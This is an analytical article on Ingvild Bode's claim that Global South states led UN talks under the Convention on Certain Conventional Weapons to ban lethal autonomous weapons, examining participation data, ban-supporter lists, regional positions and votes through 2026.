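# Ingvild Bode on the Global South and attempts to ban autonomous weapons at the UN

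## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the question Bode asked

In *Norm-making and the Global South* (2019), Ingvild Bode argued that developing states were trying to create an international norm against autonomous weapons, though she did not predict that they would succeed. She argued that scholars and commentators were slow to notice this effort because they expected such norms to come from the West. Her evidence came from UN talks in Geneva, where 28 states, most of them from the Global South, supported a preventive ban, which would prohibit the weapons before they were widely used.

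Bode, a political scientist, wrote her six-page article for the journal *Global Policy* while at the University of Kent. She is now at the University of Southern Denmark. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, which she wrote there with Huelss and colleagues, argues that states need to adopt legal norms on these weapons, because otherwise the practices of the states that use them will continue to shape the norms of warfare.

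Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. Governments talked about them for years without agreeing on a definition, partly because autonomy comes in degrees. Radar-guided guns that fire automatically at targets at short range already exist, and few delegates wanted to outlaw those. By 2019, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, states broadly agreed to concentrate on how weapons select and engage targets, but had found no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems. India proposed treating the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru thought that too restrictive.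 The talks did not end with a report that includes a characterisation of the weapons until September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons thought to cause unnecessary suffering or to harm civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in protocols attached to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States join each protocol separately. Of the 126 parties to the convention in July 2023, 109 had accepted the protocol on lasers and 97 the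 one on explosive remnants.

Any party may propose another protocol, so a ban on autonomous weapons could be a sixth protocol. The laser protocol of 1995 is an encouraging precedent because states adopted it before anyone had used the weapon.

The CCW can adopt a protocol only by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define as the absence of any formal objection. Consensus is less demanding than unanimity because a government can put its reservations about a text on record and still let it pass. But a single country can still block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2021), in *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament*, blamed the rule for letting a few countries prevent progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's review conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal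 rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" had a similar effect in November 2026.

Many governments defend consensus because disarmament affects national security, and they regard an outcome as credible and likely to be carried out only if no state has been outvoted. Ebo and Prizeman, who both work on disarmament at the UN, take this view seriously but also record the complaint, which Mexico has pressed hardest, that consensus has become a "veto power".

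The practice of deciding by consensus rests on no explicit voting rule. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Because the convention requires states to adopt later protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, adoption without a vote became the standard procedure. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the 1980 adoption had created no rule and that the parties were free to choose another method, but the parties have not done so. UN records from the next review conference contain a prepared statement affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never decided anything by vote.

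The UN discussed autonomous weapons as a human rights issue before the CCW took them up. The human rights investigator Christof Heyns published a report on them, and Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, recalls pressing governments afterwards to move the subject to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Sixteen countries on that committee supported taking it up under the CCW. The process began in November 2013, and informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. These meetings committed governments to very little, since the chairs wrote the reports under their own responsibility.

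In December 2016 the parties made the talks formal. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records their decision to establish a Group of Governmental Experts, here called the expert group, chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Despite its name, the group is in effect a conference of states. It is "open-ended", meaning that all CCW parties may take part, as may observer states, international organisations and NGOs. A year later the parties required the group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records.

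Campaigners had high hopes for the change to formal talks. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, pointed out in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* that earlier expert groups had led to new protocols, as did its member Article 36 in *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016). But the group's mandate was only to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe this wording as purposefully broad, since after three years of meetings governments still held very different views of what the problem was. By the time Bode wrote, the group had agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies in full to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but its members still disagreed about whether any new law was needed.

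### Norm-makers and norm-takers

Bode used these talks to ask who makes international norms, a question from International Relations, the academic study of world politics. By "norm" she means a standard of appropriate behaviour, whether or not it is written into law. Older theories in the field gave weak states little role in making norms. Neorealists explain international rules by the distribution of power, and neoliberals by bargaining among self-interested states. Constructivists focused on ideas instead, but in Bode's account this mostly did not give weak states the larger role it should have. Early constructivist studies still placed the making of norms in a Western centre and treated Southern states as adopters, hence the paired terms norm-maker and norm-taker.

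Bode objects that this vocabulary reinforces the hierarchy it describes, and she also thinks it gets the history wrong. The UN Charter of 1945 provides for the equal rights of men and women because a handful of Latin American women, above all Bertha Lutz of Brazil, worked for it at the San Francisco conference. In the 1970s developing countries used the UN to press for a New International Economic Order, a programme of fairer terms for poorer economies. Her examples don't support her point equally well. Lutz and her allies succeeded, but they were a few determined delegates, whereas the economic campaign was a collective effort by states that people remember more for the attempt than for what it changed.

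Other scholars had already begun to revise this picture by studying "localisation", the way governments, regional bodies and communities reinterpret a norm when they put it into practice after its adoption. A state that adopts an outside model of the rule of law, for instance, has to decide what the model means in its own courts and ministries. Southern actors have a real role in this account, but Bode's reservation is that it begins only after someone else has written the norm, so they have a say over what it means at home but little over its content.

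A newer group of studies looks at norms that start in the South. The political scientist Amitav Acharya introduced the idea of "norm subsidiarity", in which weaker states create rules to protect their autonomy from stronger ones. Phillip Stalley traced the environmental principle that all states share responsibility, but not equally, back to the periphery. Bode places her article among these studies. She looks for norm-making at the international level, in the meetings where states argue over what a new rule should contain.

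Scholars call an actor who attempts this a norm entrepreneur. Bode takes her definition from Annika Björkdahl, who describes someone committed to an idea who sets out to change existing norms and shift the behaviour of others towards the new one. Scholars have usually attributed this role to Western democracies, especially the Scandinavian countries. Small and middle powers cannot compel others, so they rely on other means, and the studies Bode cites identify two. One is to use an institutional platform, such as a treaty conference, where a small state has a seat and a right to speak whatever its military strength. The other is to form coalitions with NGOs, which can bring expertise and public pressure that a small foreign ministry lacks. The usual examples are the treaties on chemical weapons (1993), landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

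Bode sees no analytical reason why Southern states should not use the same two strategies, and she looked for both in Geneva. This is a fair way to find out whether these states behave as norm entrepreneurs, but it is a much weaker test of influence, because a government can speak at every meeting with the support of every NGO without changing the law.

### The nuclear ban treaty as a precedent

Her main precedent is the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which a UN conference adopted in July 2017. An NGO coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, worked with a group of governments to put the humanitarian effects of these weapons at the centre of the debate. The group included Mexico, and Costa Rica, Chile and South Africa joined later. These governments had agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to do without nuclear weapons, and they also resented what they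 saw as the nuclear powers' failure to disarm in return. Many Western governments with a record in humanitarian arms control stayed out of the talks, which Bode attributes to their place in the American alliance system.

Bode counts 98 of the 122 states that voted for the treaty, or 80%, as part of the Global South, which she defines as the countries on the OECD's list of those eligible for development aid. That share is less striking than it looks because developing countries clearly outnumber the rest in the main UN bodies, as she notes, and would make up most of nearly any large majority there. Which states led the effort and which stayed away is better evidence for her case. She quotes the scholar Ramesh Thakur, who thought the treaty might prove historic because small and non-Western states had forced it through "against the will of most Western countries and all major powers".

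Supporters of a treaty cannot force it through the CCW. The nuclear treaty passed because its supporters could vote for it, but in the CCW a single objector could block a protocol that 122 states supported. The comparison therefore holds for who promotes new norms, but it is a poor guide to what their efforts can achieve in Geneva.

Rosert recounts that some CCW members opposed bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and that willing governments and NGOs then negotiated both bans elsewhere, in what became known as the Ottawa and Oslo processes. Coalitions with NGOs succeeded in those cases, but only after supporters moved the negotiations out of the CCW. In its first forty years, the CCW produced only one new ban on a category of weapon, blinding lasers.

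The nuclear powers have also stayed out of the nuclear ban. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Bode accepts that the ban's likely impact is primarily normative, in that it may discredit nuclear weapons without removing any. A ban on autonomous weapons would start from the same position if the leading military powers refused to join. Its value would then depend on how far a norm can influence states that reject it. Rosert sees such influence as a reason for staying in the CCW. She argues that opponents who hear the humanitarian arguments year after year gradually adjust their positions and conduct, and that this effect would fade if the supporters met separately. Her remedy was to keep the forum and replace consensus with a two-thirds majority. Governments elsewhere in the UN seem to be losing patience. Ebo and Prizeman describe a trend towards placing new disarmament negotiations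 under the General Assembly's rules, which allow a vote when consensus fails.

### Galliott, Germany and the charge of Western bias

Bode found the old division of roles still present in commentary on the Geneva talks. She cites, for example, Jai Galliott, an Australian defence analyst, who wrote for ABC News in August 2018 that the campaign against killer robots had encouraged "ill-informed countries" to sign up to a ban. She reads him as attributing Southern states' cooperation with NGOs to the states' lack of information, and so placing them below the NGOs.

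However, Galliott's case against a ban is mainly about the weapons themselves. In an opinion piece that his university, UNSW, republished after the 2016 meeting, he argued that people keep meaningful control of such machines through the work of programmers and engineers, even if nobody is present at the moment of attack. He accused campaigners of using alarmist language and thought many people credited the machines with near-human abilities. He feared that a ban would hold back weapons that could make war less destructive.

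Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, made that fear concrete. They proposed weapons that recognise a Red Cross symbol, a protected building or a sign of surrender, and then abort a strike that a human has ordered. They preferred this simpler design to a machine that reasons about everything the laws of war permit, which they thought was more likely to introduce fatal errors. The idea is appealing, but it is a weak argument against the ban under discussion in Geneva, because the weapon is given its target and the software can only call off the strike. A treaty could prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves and still allow a missile that aborts a strike on a hospital. Galliott and Scholz saw a conflict because they thought the campaign wanted a complete ban on AI in weapons.

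Bode does not answer Galliott on these points because she deliberately set aside the arguments for and against a ban to study who was making them. She criticizes only his explanation of why certain countries supported a ban, and her criticism is partly persuasive. In the earlier piece, he had singled out "undeveloped nations" among the critics of the weapons and worried about the harm to "advanced states". But he also thought the NGOs were confused, and many of those were Western.

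Her other example is the hope that Germany would champion a ban. In *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*, Shalal (2019) reported on activists who gathered in Berlin in March 2019, including Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. A week earlier, Human Rights Watch (2019) had called on Germany to launch treaty negotiations. Two German coalition agreements had endorsed a ban, but the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was pursuing a non-binding declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed anything stronger.

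More than two dozen Southern states were by then on record in favour of a ban, so the activists' search for a Western leader seems to fit Bode's description. But they also had a tactical reason for seeking one. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and co-founder of the campaign, told reporters that with German leadership "we'd soon have the rest of Europe behind it". Where any government can object, winning over a hesitant one may help more than adding another supporter, and a campaigner could believe this without doubting that Mexico or Brazil could lead.

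## Which states took part

Bode first counted who contributed to the talks, to show that Southern states were already leading the effort. She covered the seven CCW meetings on autonomous weapons from May 2014 to March 2019, three informal and four of the expert group. She counted a statement in the debate or a working paper submitted before it as a "formal contribution". She took the data from the lists of statements published for each meeting by Reaching Critical Will, an NGO that follows disarmament talks.

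The CCW then had 125 parties, and Bode classed 72 of them as Southern. Over the whole period, 74 parties contributed at least once, 39 from the South and 35 from the North. Southern contributions doubled between 2014 and 2018. The number of ban supporters that contributed rose from five to 18, out of an eventual 28. Bode concluded that Southern participation was growing and linked the growth particularly to states that wanted a ban.

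Southern parties were less likely to contribute than Northern ones. About 54% of Southern parties contributed (39 of 72), compared with about 66% of Northern parties (35 of 53), though Bode does not calculate these rates herself. The South supplied more contributors because it had more parties.

Such gaps are common in disarmament talks. Minor (2016), in *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums*, studied thirteen processes between 2010 and 2014 for the NGO Article 36. She found that lower-income countries were less likely to attend meetings, speak at them or hold formal roles, and that they sent smaller delegations. Bode reasonably cites this research to explain why Southern activism on autonomous weapons deserves attention. However, she gives no participation rate for any other forum, so her figures are not enough to establish whether the gap was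 smaller in these talks than elsewhere.

Minor also found that lower-income countries were less likely to belong to disarmament treaties. Bode points out that Egypt and Indonesia, two vocal members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, are not parties to the CCW. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, shows that Iran, Malaysia and Ethiopia are not parties either. Egypt signed the convention in 1981 but has never ratified it. As observers, these states have no part in the consensus.

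The doubling of Southern contributions is weaker evidence than it appears, because states met once in 2014 and twice in 2018, which gave them more chances to contribute. Bode notes that the numbers for 2019, which were lower, did not include a second meeting due that August, but she makes no similar allowance when comparing 2014 with 2018. The treaty had also gained members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* lists seven Southern states that joined between the 2014 meeting and April 2019, including Algeria, Iraq and Palestine, which all came to support a ban. Northern contributions rose over the same years too.

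However, a count of states doesn't show how often each one spoke. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), 54 states spoke at the November 2017 meeting, and 13 of them spoke in the general debate, the discussion of the chair's paper and the debate on what to do next. Eight of those 13 were on the campaign's list of ban supporters a year later: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Cuba, Pakistan and Panama. This is only one meeting, but it fits Bode's claim that supporters of a ban were among the most active participants. Some statements were also made for whole groups, such as one that Venezuela delivered for the NAM, so a count of national contributions would leave out a small state that let the NAM speak for it.

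### Which countries count as Southern

Bode's use of the OECD aid list makes her count easy to repeat, but the list is based on income and has little to do with diplomatic alignment. The edition she cites, the OECD's *DAC List of ODA Recipients* for 2018 to 2020, includes Turkey, Ukraine, Belarus and Serbia but leaves out Saudi Arabia and Uruguay, which therefore count as Northern. Turkey is the most awkward case, because its statements add to the Southern total even though it is a NATO member and campaigners listed it in 2018 among the opponents of a new treaty.

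Chile, by contrast, is not on the list Bode cites, but she treats it as Southern. It supported a ban, and she names only Austria and the Holy See as exceptions among the ban's supporters. Chile left the list on 1 January 2018, together with Uruguay and Seychelles, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Report 2018* (2018). Calling Chile Southern is defensible because it was eligible for aid during the first four years of the talks, but the label does not follow from her stated rule.

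Comparing the treaty's April 2019 membership with the 2018 list gives 75 Southern parties, three more than Bode found. If her count of 39 Southern contributors is right, the share of Southern parties that contributed falls to 52% and the Northern share rises to 70%. This small correction widens the gap between the two groups but does not change her general picture.

### The 28 supporters of a ban

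The figure of 28 comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), which kept a running list of governments that had called for a ban. Bode cites the edition of 13 April 2018, *Country Views on Killer Robots*, which has only 26 names. El Salvador and Morocco called for a ban on 22 November 2018, and the campaign issued a list of 28 the same day. The names in Bode's article match the November list, so her number is correct and only the citation is out of date.

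Three of the 28, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, were not parties to the CCW. Excluding them and Austria, the Holy See and Chile leaves 22 Southern parties that had called for a ban, about 29% of the 75. Among Northern parties, including Chile, the share was 6%. Bode is therefore right that support for a ban was overwhelmingly Southern, but this does not mean that most of the South had endorsed one. Many of the remaining Southern states belonged to the NAM or to the African Group, the African states acting together at the UN, and both groups had issued joint statements in favour of new law. The campaign noted these statements separately and asked governments to confirm them individually.

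The poorest countries were the least likely to be on the list. Of the 19 CCW parties that the OECD classes as least developed, only Djibouti and Uganda were on it, compared with 13 of the 34 upper-middle-income parties. Minor's finding about income seems to hold within the South too. The label "Global South" hides this difference because it groups Brazil with Burundi.

Bode's count of contributing ban supporters rose from five to 18. The campaign's dates suggest that this happened both because new countries started to speak and because countries already in the debate changed their position. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the five states that called for a ban at the May 2014 meeting were Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. Of the 23 states that joined the list later, 11, including Brazil, Mexico and China, had already spoken about autonomous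 weapons at the UN by the end of 2014 without calling for a ban. Brazil first spoke in May 2013 and called for a ban in November 2017. The other 12 had not spoken before 2015, and six of them (Bolivia, Djibouti, Panama, Peru, Venezuela and Zimbabwe) called for a ban on the day of their first recorded statement.

The states that changed position are the better evidence that norm entrepreneurs had an effect. But the date of an announcement does not show why a government made it. Brazil may have found the arguments persuasive, or may have waited for the talks to become formal before committing.

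The same dates help explain the jump in contributions that Bode found after 2016. By November 2018, 90 countries had spoken about autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum, 81 of them before 2017. The creation of the expert group therefore seems to have brought back countries that had already spoken more than it attracted new ones.

China is the most doubtful name on the list. The campaign marked it with an asterisk because China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production, which would let states keep building and stockpiling them. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, argues that China's definition of the weapons also excludes those likely to be used on a battlefield. In his view, this allows China to side with smaller Southern states in public while avoiding steps towards an effective ban. He adds that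 China is developing autonomous vehicles and exploring the use of AI to support its weapons.

Bode includes China in the 28 without mentioning the asterisk. Removing China lowers the total only to 27, but China was the only leading military power on the list. The campaign listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France among the dozen or so states opposed to negotiating a treaty at all.

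### Votes and tallies since 2019

Later totals are much larger. Halfway through the CCW review conference of November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, 163 had voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, as the coalition reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The states behind the figures of 28, 98 and 163 were agreeing to different things, so the increase doesn't show that a single movement grew almost sixfold.

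The 28 wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, whereas a binding instrument may restrict some weapons without banning all of them. Human Rights Watch (2020) reviewed the positions of 97 countries and found that most wanted a new treaty to keep human control over the use of force, but only 30 explicitly sought a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) also listed 30 that March, after adding Jordan and Namibia, up from Bode's 28 sixteen months earlier. Much of the gap between 28 and 98 must therefore come from counting support for a binding instrument rather than for a ban.

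A vote for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to even less. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in November 2023, stressed the urgent need to address concerns about them and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report. The General Assembly's First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Of the twelve states that the campaign had named in 2018 as opponents of a new treaty, only Russia voted against. Some of the others may have changed their minds, but a government could also vote for a report without wanting a treaty.

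In the 2023 vote, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger joined Russia in voting against the resolution, and all four are on the OECD list that Bode used. China, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which are also on the list, abstained, as did Israel and Saudi Arabia. Hoppenbrouwers observes that most of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained were Southern, and so rejects the idea of a South united against autonomous weapons. He is right that the South was not united, although far more Southern states voted in favour. China's abstention is another reason to doubt its place among the 28, since a committed supporter of a ban would have had little to fear from a request for views.

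Support for these resolutions has not grown since. In committee, 161 states voted in favour in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), 156 in 2025 (by Stop Killer Robots' count) and 163 in 2026. The full Assembly votes again on each text, and 164 states supported the 2025 resolution there, eight more than in committee a few weeks before (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Since the count for a single text can shift that much, small changes from year to year mean little. The 2025 resolution also made a stronger request than the 2023 one, which sought views and a report. It asked the expert group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations.

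States outside the CCW, such as Egypt and Indonesia, can also vote in the General Assembly, so its totals are a poor guide to the balance of opinion among CCW parties. A better measure is the number of states ready to start negotiating on the draft prepared by the expert group's chair. Brazil spoke for 42 such countries in September 2025, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states favoured moving to negotiations in September 2026, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Seventy is a majority of the 128 parties on UNODA's 2025 list, but opening negotiations requires consensus.

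## What the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group and Latin American states argued for

Bode based her account of what Southern states wanted from the talks on what she calls a "cursory" overview of selected official statements, her own observations from two meetings of the expert group, in November 2017 and August 2018, and interviews with two unnamed experts. She doesn't say how she chose the statements, so readers can't tell how typical they were. NGO observers kept fuller records of some of the same meetings. These mostly support her account but differ from it in one important way, on what the NAM wanted.

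The interviews took place on 25 and 26 April 2017, more than six months before the expert group first met, so they are evidence only about the early years. One interviewee recalled that Southern countries at first saw the weapons as a "science fiction issue that does not affect them directly". The other described cynicism among Southern disarmament specialists, who doubted that the talks could help because powerful countries would do what they liked with their weapons. Better information might overcome the first attitude, but the second is a judgement about power, and the later course of the talks gave it some support. But two people cannot represent some seventy governments, and the calls for a ban in May 2014 show that indifference was far from universal.

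### Pakistan's early interest

Bode identifies Pakistan as the first Southern state to deliver statements on autonomous weapons. She attributes its interest partly to targeted killings by drone on Pakistani territory. People controlled those drones remotely, but like autonomous weapons, the drones allowed a state to strike inside another country at little risk to its own forces. Other early Southern statements, such as India's in 2014, also centred on sovereignty and territorial integrity, which are long-standing NAM concerns.

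Pakistan has stayed prominent in the talks. Its ambassador presided over the 2016 review conference that created the expert group, and was the first from a NAM country to hold that post, according to United Nations records. By Automated Decision Research's count, only Russia and Austria spoke more often than Pakistan in the expert group in March 2026.

Pakistan's motives are more mixed than the term "norm entrepreneur" implies. Hoppenbrouwers finds that Pakistan supports legal restrictions but gives particular weight to the risk that new weapons will undermine strategic stability by making a conflict escalate. In 2023 its delegate told the expert group that humanitarian measures were no substitute for dealing with security. Pakistan is also setting aside money for military AI, and Hoppenbrouwers thinks that without a treaty it would prefer to match India's weapons. A government that fears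 a rival's weapons has a good reason to want a treaty binding both sides, so Pakistan's support may well be sincere, though it probably depends on what India does.

### The Non-Aligned Movement's call for new law

The Non-Aligned Movement delivered its first joint statement on autonomous weapons in November 2017. Bode reads it as urging states to move towards a negotiating mandate and a preventive ban, because of growing concern about how the weapons change warfare and might lower the threshold for using force.

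Observers at the meeting recorded a broader demand. Acheson (2017) wrote in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, a daily report for Reaching Critical Will, that the NAM wanted the expert group to work out elements of an instrument that would "ban or restrict" the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* describes the NAM as hoping for "prohibitions and regulations". The campaign wanted a total ban and had good reason to report a call for one, so its wording is good evidence that the NAM asked for something less definite.

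Bode's reading has some support, because the NAM also wanted all CCW parties to refrain from developing or using the weapons until a treaty was in place. In *Report on Activities*, her account of the meeting as the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2018) describes this moratorium as "pending a more comprehensive ban". But a government that wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others could also have endorsed the NAM's statement.

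According to the campaign, most states were not calling for a binding instrument when the week began, but most were by the end of it, largely because of the NAM. The NAM statement, delivered by a Venezuelan diplomat, added more than 100 countries to the total. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) records that two days later Cuba referred to the statement when it asked for the meeting's report to record the "huge majority" in favour of a binding instrument, and that Brazil backed the NAM's position. The draft report did not mention the majority, and Brazil complained about the omission.

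Bode also reports two similar joint statements from April and August 2018. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations" among the options. This is the NAM's wording, but the report does not name the option's sponsor.

The NAM set out its position more fully in its *Working paper* (2022). It defined autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage a target without the direct control or supervision of a human. It also insisted that all weapons remain under direct human control and supervision "at all times". Together, these positions rule out every autonomous weapon as the NAM defines it. Yet the NAM again asked for an instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and did not call for a total ban or a moratorium in the paper. It may have intended the regulations for semi-autonomous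 weapons, which it also wanted the group to discuss, or it may have chosen wording that members with different views could all accept.

The NAM's other positions had changed little since 2017. It still held that political declarations and codes of conduct could not replace a treaty. It also wanted the expert group to consider the risk of an arms race and the technology gap between states.

### The African Group's moral argument

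In April 2018, South Africa delivered a statement for the African Group that called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" for people to let machines decide who lives or dies. Bode treats this as support for a ban, and the blunter wording makes that reading less doubtful.

The African Group objected to handing the decision to machines at all, so making them better at telling civilians from soldiers would not resolve its objection. The phrase "public conscience" comes from the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war under which principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Algeria had made a similar appeal in the expert group five months earlier.

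In November 2017 Uganda argued that without a prohibition or moratorium, states would develop and test autonomous weapons. It also asked where they were most likely to do so, "given the way the world operates today", in Acheson's paraphrase. Palestine later warned that the weapons would be tested on people in the Global South. This argument is some of the best evidence for Bode's claim that Southern states brought their own priorities, because it is based on the South's position in the world, whereas a Northern government could share the African Group's moral objection.

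In April 2024 representatives of West African states met in Sierra Leone and issued the Freetown communiqué. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an analysis by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, describes the communiqué as supporting negotiations on binding "prohibitions and restrictions". The African Group has taken the same position in Geneva. In September 2026 it called the text then before the expert group "a sufficient foundation for negotiations", a much more procedural demand than the 2018 one.

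Hassen doubts that Africa has a common position yet. Most African states backed the General Assembly resolution of October 2026, and Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone co-sponsored it, but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. Burundi had voted against the previous year's resolution, so its abstention brought it closer to the other African states.

### Latin America and human control

Latin American governments developed much of the legal argument. In 2014 Brazil questioned whether machines could ever distinguish civilians from combatants, and Mexico spoke of the weapons' "negative consequences". Ecuador called it unacceptable to delegate the decision to kill to a machine, and repeated this in 2015 and 2016.

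By November 2017 these states were answering their opponents in detail. The Netherlands saw no need for a ban as long as people kept meaningful control in the "wider loop", which includes planning an attack and deciding to deploy the weapon. Brazil replied that control in the wider loop helps to establish who is responsible for an attack, but not which weapons are compatible with the laws of war. It argued that a weapon is compatible with those laws only if people have control in the "inner loop", where the weapon selects and attacks a particular target. The same reply applies to Galliott's point about programmers and engineers.

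Argentina doubted that commanders could understand a weapon's programming well enough to be criminally liable for using it. If they couldn't, it argued, responsibility would be so diffuse that nobody would be punished. Panama wanted a ban before development of the weapons created powerful interests in keeping them.

Brazil called for a ban at this meeting, but it also wanted the report to say that most states favoured an instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". Cuba proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. States were therefore already proposing the combined approach, which most supporters of a treaty now favour, while the list of countries calling for a ban was still growing.

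The concept of human control gave this approach a legal basis. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, that is, over selecting and attacking targets. According to Bode, Costa Rica in 2018 and Brazil in 2019 also wanted to base new law on this concept. Such a rule would prohibit weapons that people cannot control and limit how armed forces use the rest. A government could support it without deciding whether every weapon with some autonomy should be illegal.

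The arguments for new law also broadened. Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes Ecuador as saying it was unclear how the laws of war apply to these weapons, whereas Algeria thought existing law insufficient. A non-binding guide to existing law might satisfy Ecuador's concern but not Algeria's. At a UN meeting in May 2025, Algeria argued that the weapons threaten the right to life by removing human judgement from decisions to use lethal force, and El Salvador also raised human rights objections (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Because human rights law also applies in peacetime, these arguments extend to policing, which the laws of war do not cover.

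Latin American and Caribbean governments discussed autonomous weapons at a regional conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. They committed in the resulting Belén communiqué to work towards new international law, and the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration. Hoppenbrouwers argues that such commitments make it harder for governments to change position if their security situation changes. In May 2023, a group of mainly smaller Southern states submitted a complete draft of a sixth CCW protocol to the expert group.

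Brazil's statement for 42 countries in September 2025 was more modest. It acknowledged that the chair's text was still "a work in progress" but called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The statement had the backing of 44 countries that November, when they submitted it as a working paper, and 47 a year after the original. By the review conference of November 2026, supporters of a treaty were also discussing deadlines. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, according to Løvold.

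### Working with institutions and NGOs

Both strategies Bode identifies, using an institutional platform and working with NGOs, appear in these records. The joint statements, working papers and draft protocol all use a treaty body as a platform. Holding office in that body is weaker evidence of this strategy, since India chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018 but its government considers existing law sufficient.

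The CCW also needs money from states to hold meetings. The expert group was due to meet for the first time in April 2017, but the CCW's president postponed the meeting and then cancelled it after warning about unpaid contributions. Wareham records that Brazil, one of the leading advocates of new law, owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. The campaign appealed to Brazil to pay, and it did so later that year, which allowed the group to meet.

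These states worked closely with NGOs. Mexico's UN mission and the campaign held a joint briefing for delegates in New York in October 2017. In Geneva the following month, the campaign told governments that the NAM had shown how many states wanted negotiations, and repeated Brazil's remark that there was now "critical mass" (Human Rights Watch, 2017). A year later it endorsed the proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile (Human Rights Watch, 2018). When China objected to listing NGOs by name as participants in the 2017 report, Brazil and Chile were among the states that defended the reference. By the following year the campaign listed China as a supporter of a ban, so states that supported a ban did not always cooperate with NGOs.

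Southern governments were so close to the campaign that it is hard to say who was leading whom. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, report that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign with bringing the subject to the UN. The idea of meaningful human control also came from an NGO. Bode's claim that the South was "taking the lead" is more convincing as a comparison with Western governments such as Norway and Canada, which is how she makes it. Scholars call those governments norm entrepreneurs even though they also relied on NGOs, so it would be unfair to deny Southern governments the title for that reason.

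### Do the methods of earlier bans fit?

Bode regards these strategies as typical of successful norm-making. Rosert and Sauer accept that campaigns can change governments' minds but doubt that this one had adapted its methods to autonomous weapons. They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines on how each described the problem, whom it mobilised and which institution it used.

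The earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines each had a simple message about a recognisable weapon, that blinding is cruel or that mines maim civilians. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Autonomy causes no characteristic injury, and when Rosert and Sauer wrote, there were no pictures of victims or data showing a global crisis. They thought the name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem seem futuristic. They also thought it was risky to argue that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, because better technology might one day make that untrue.

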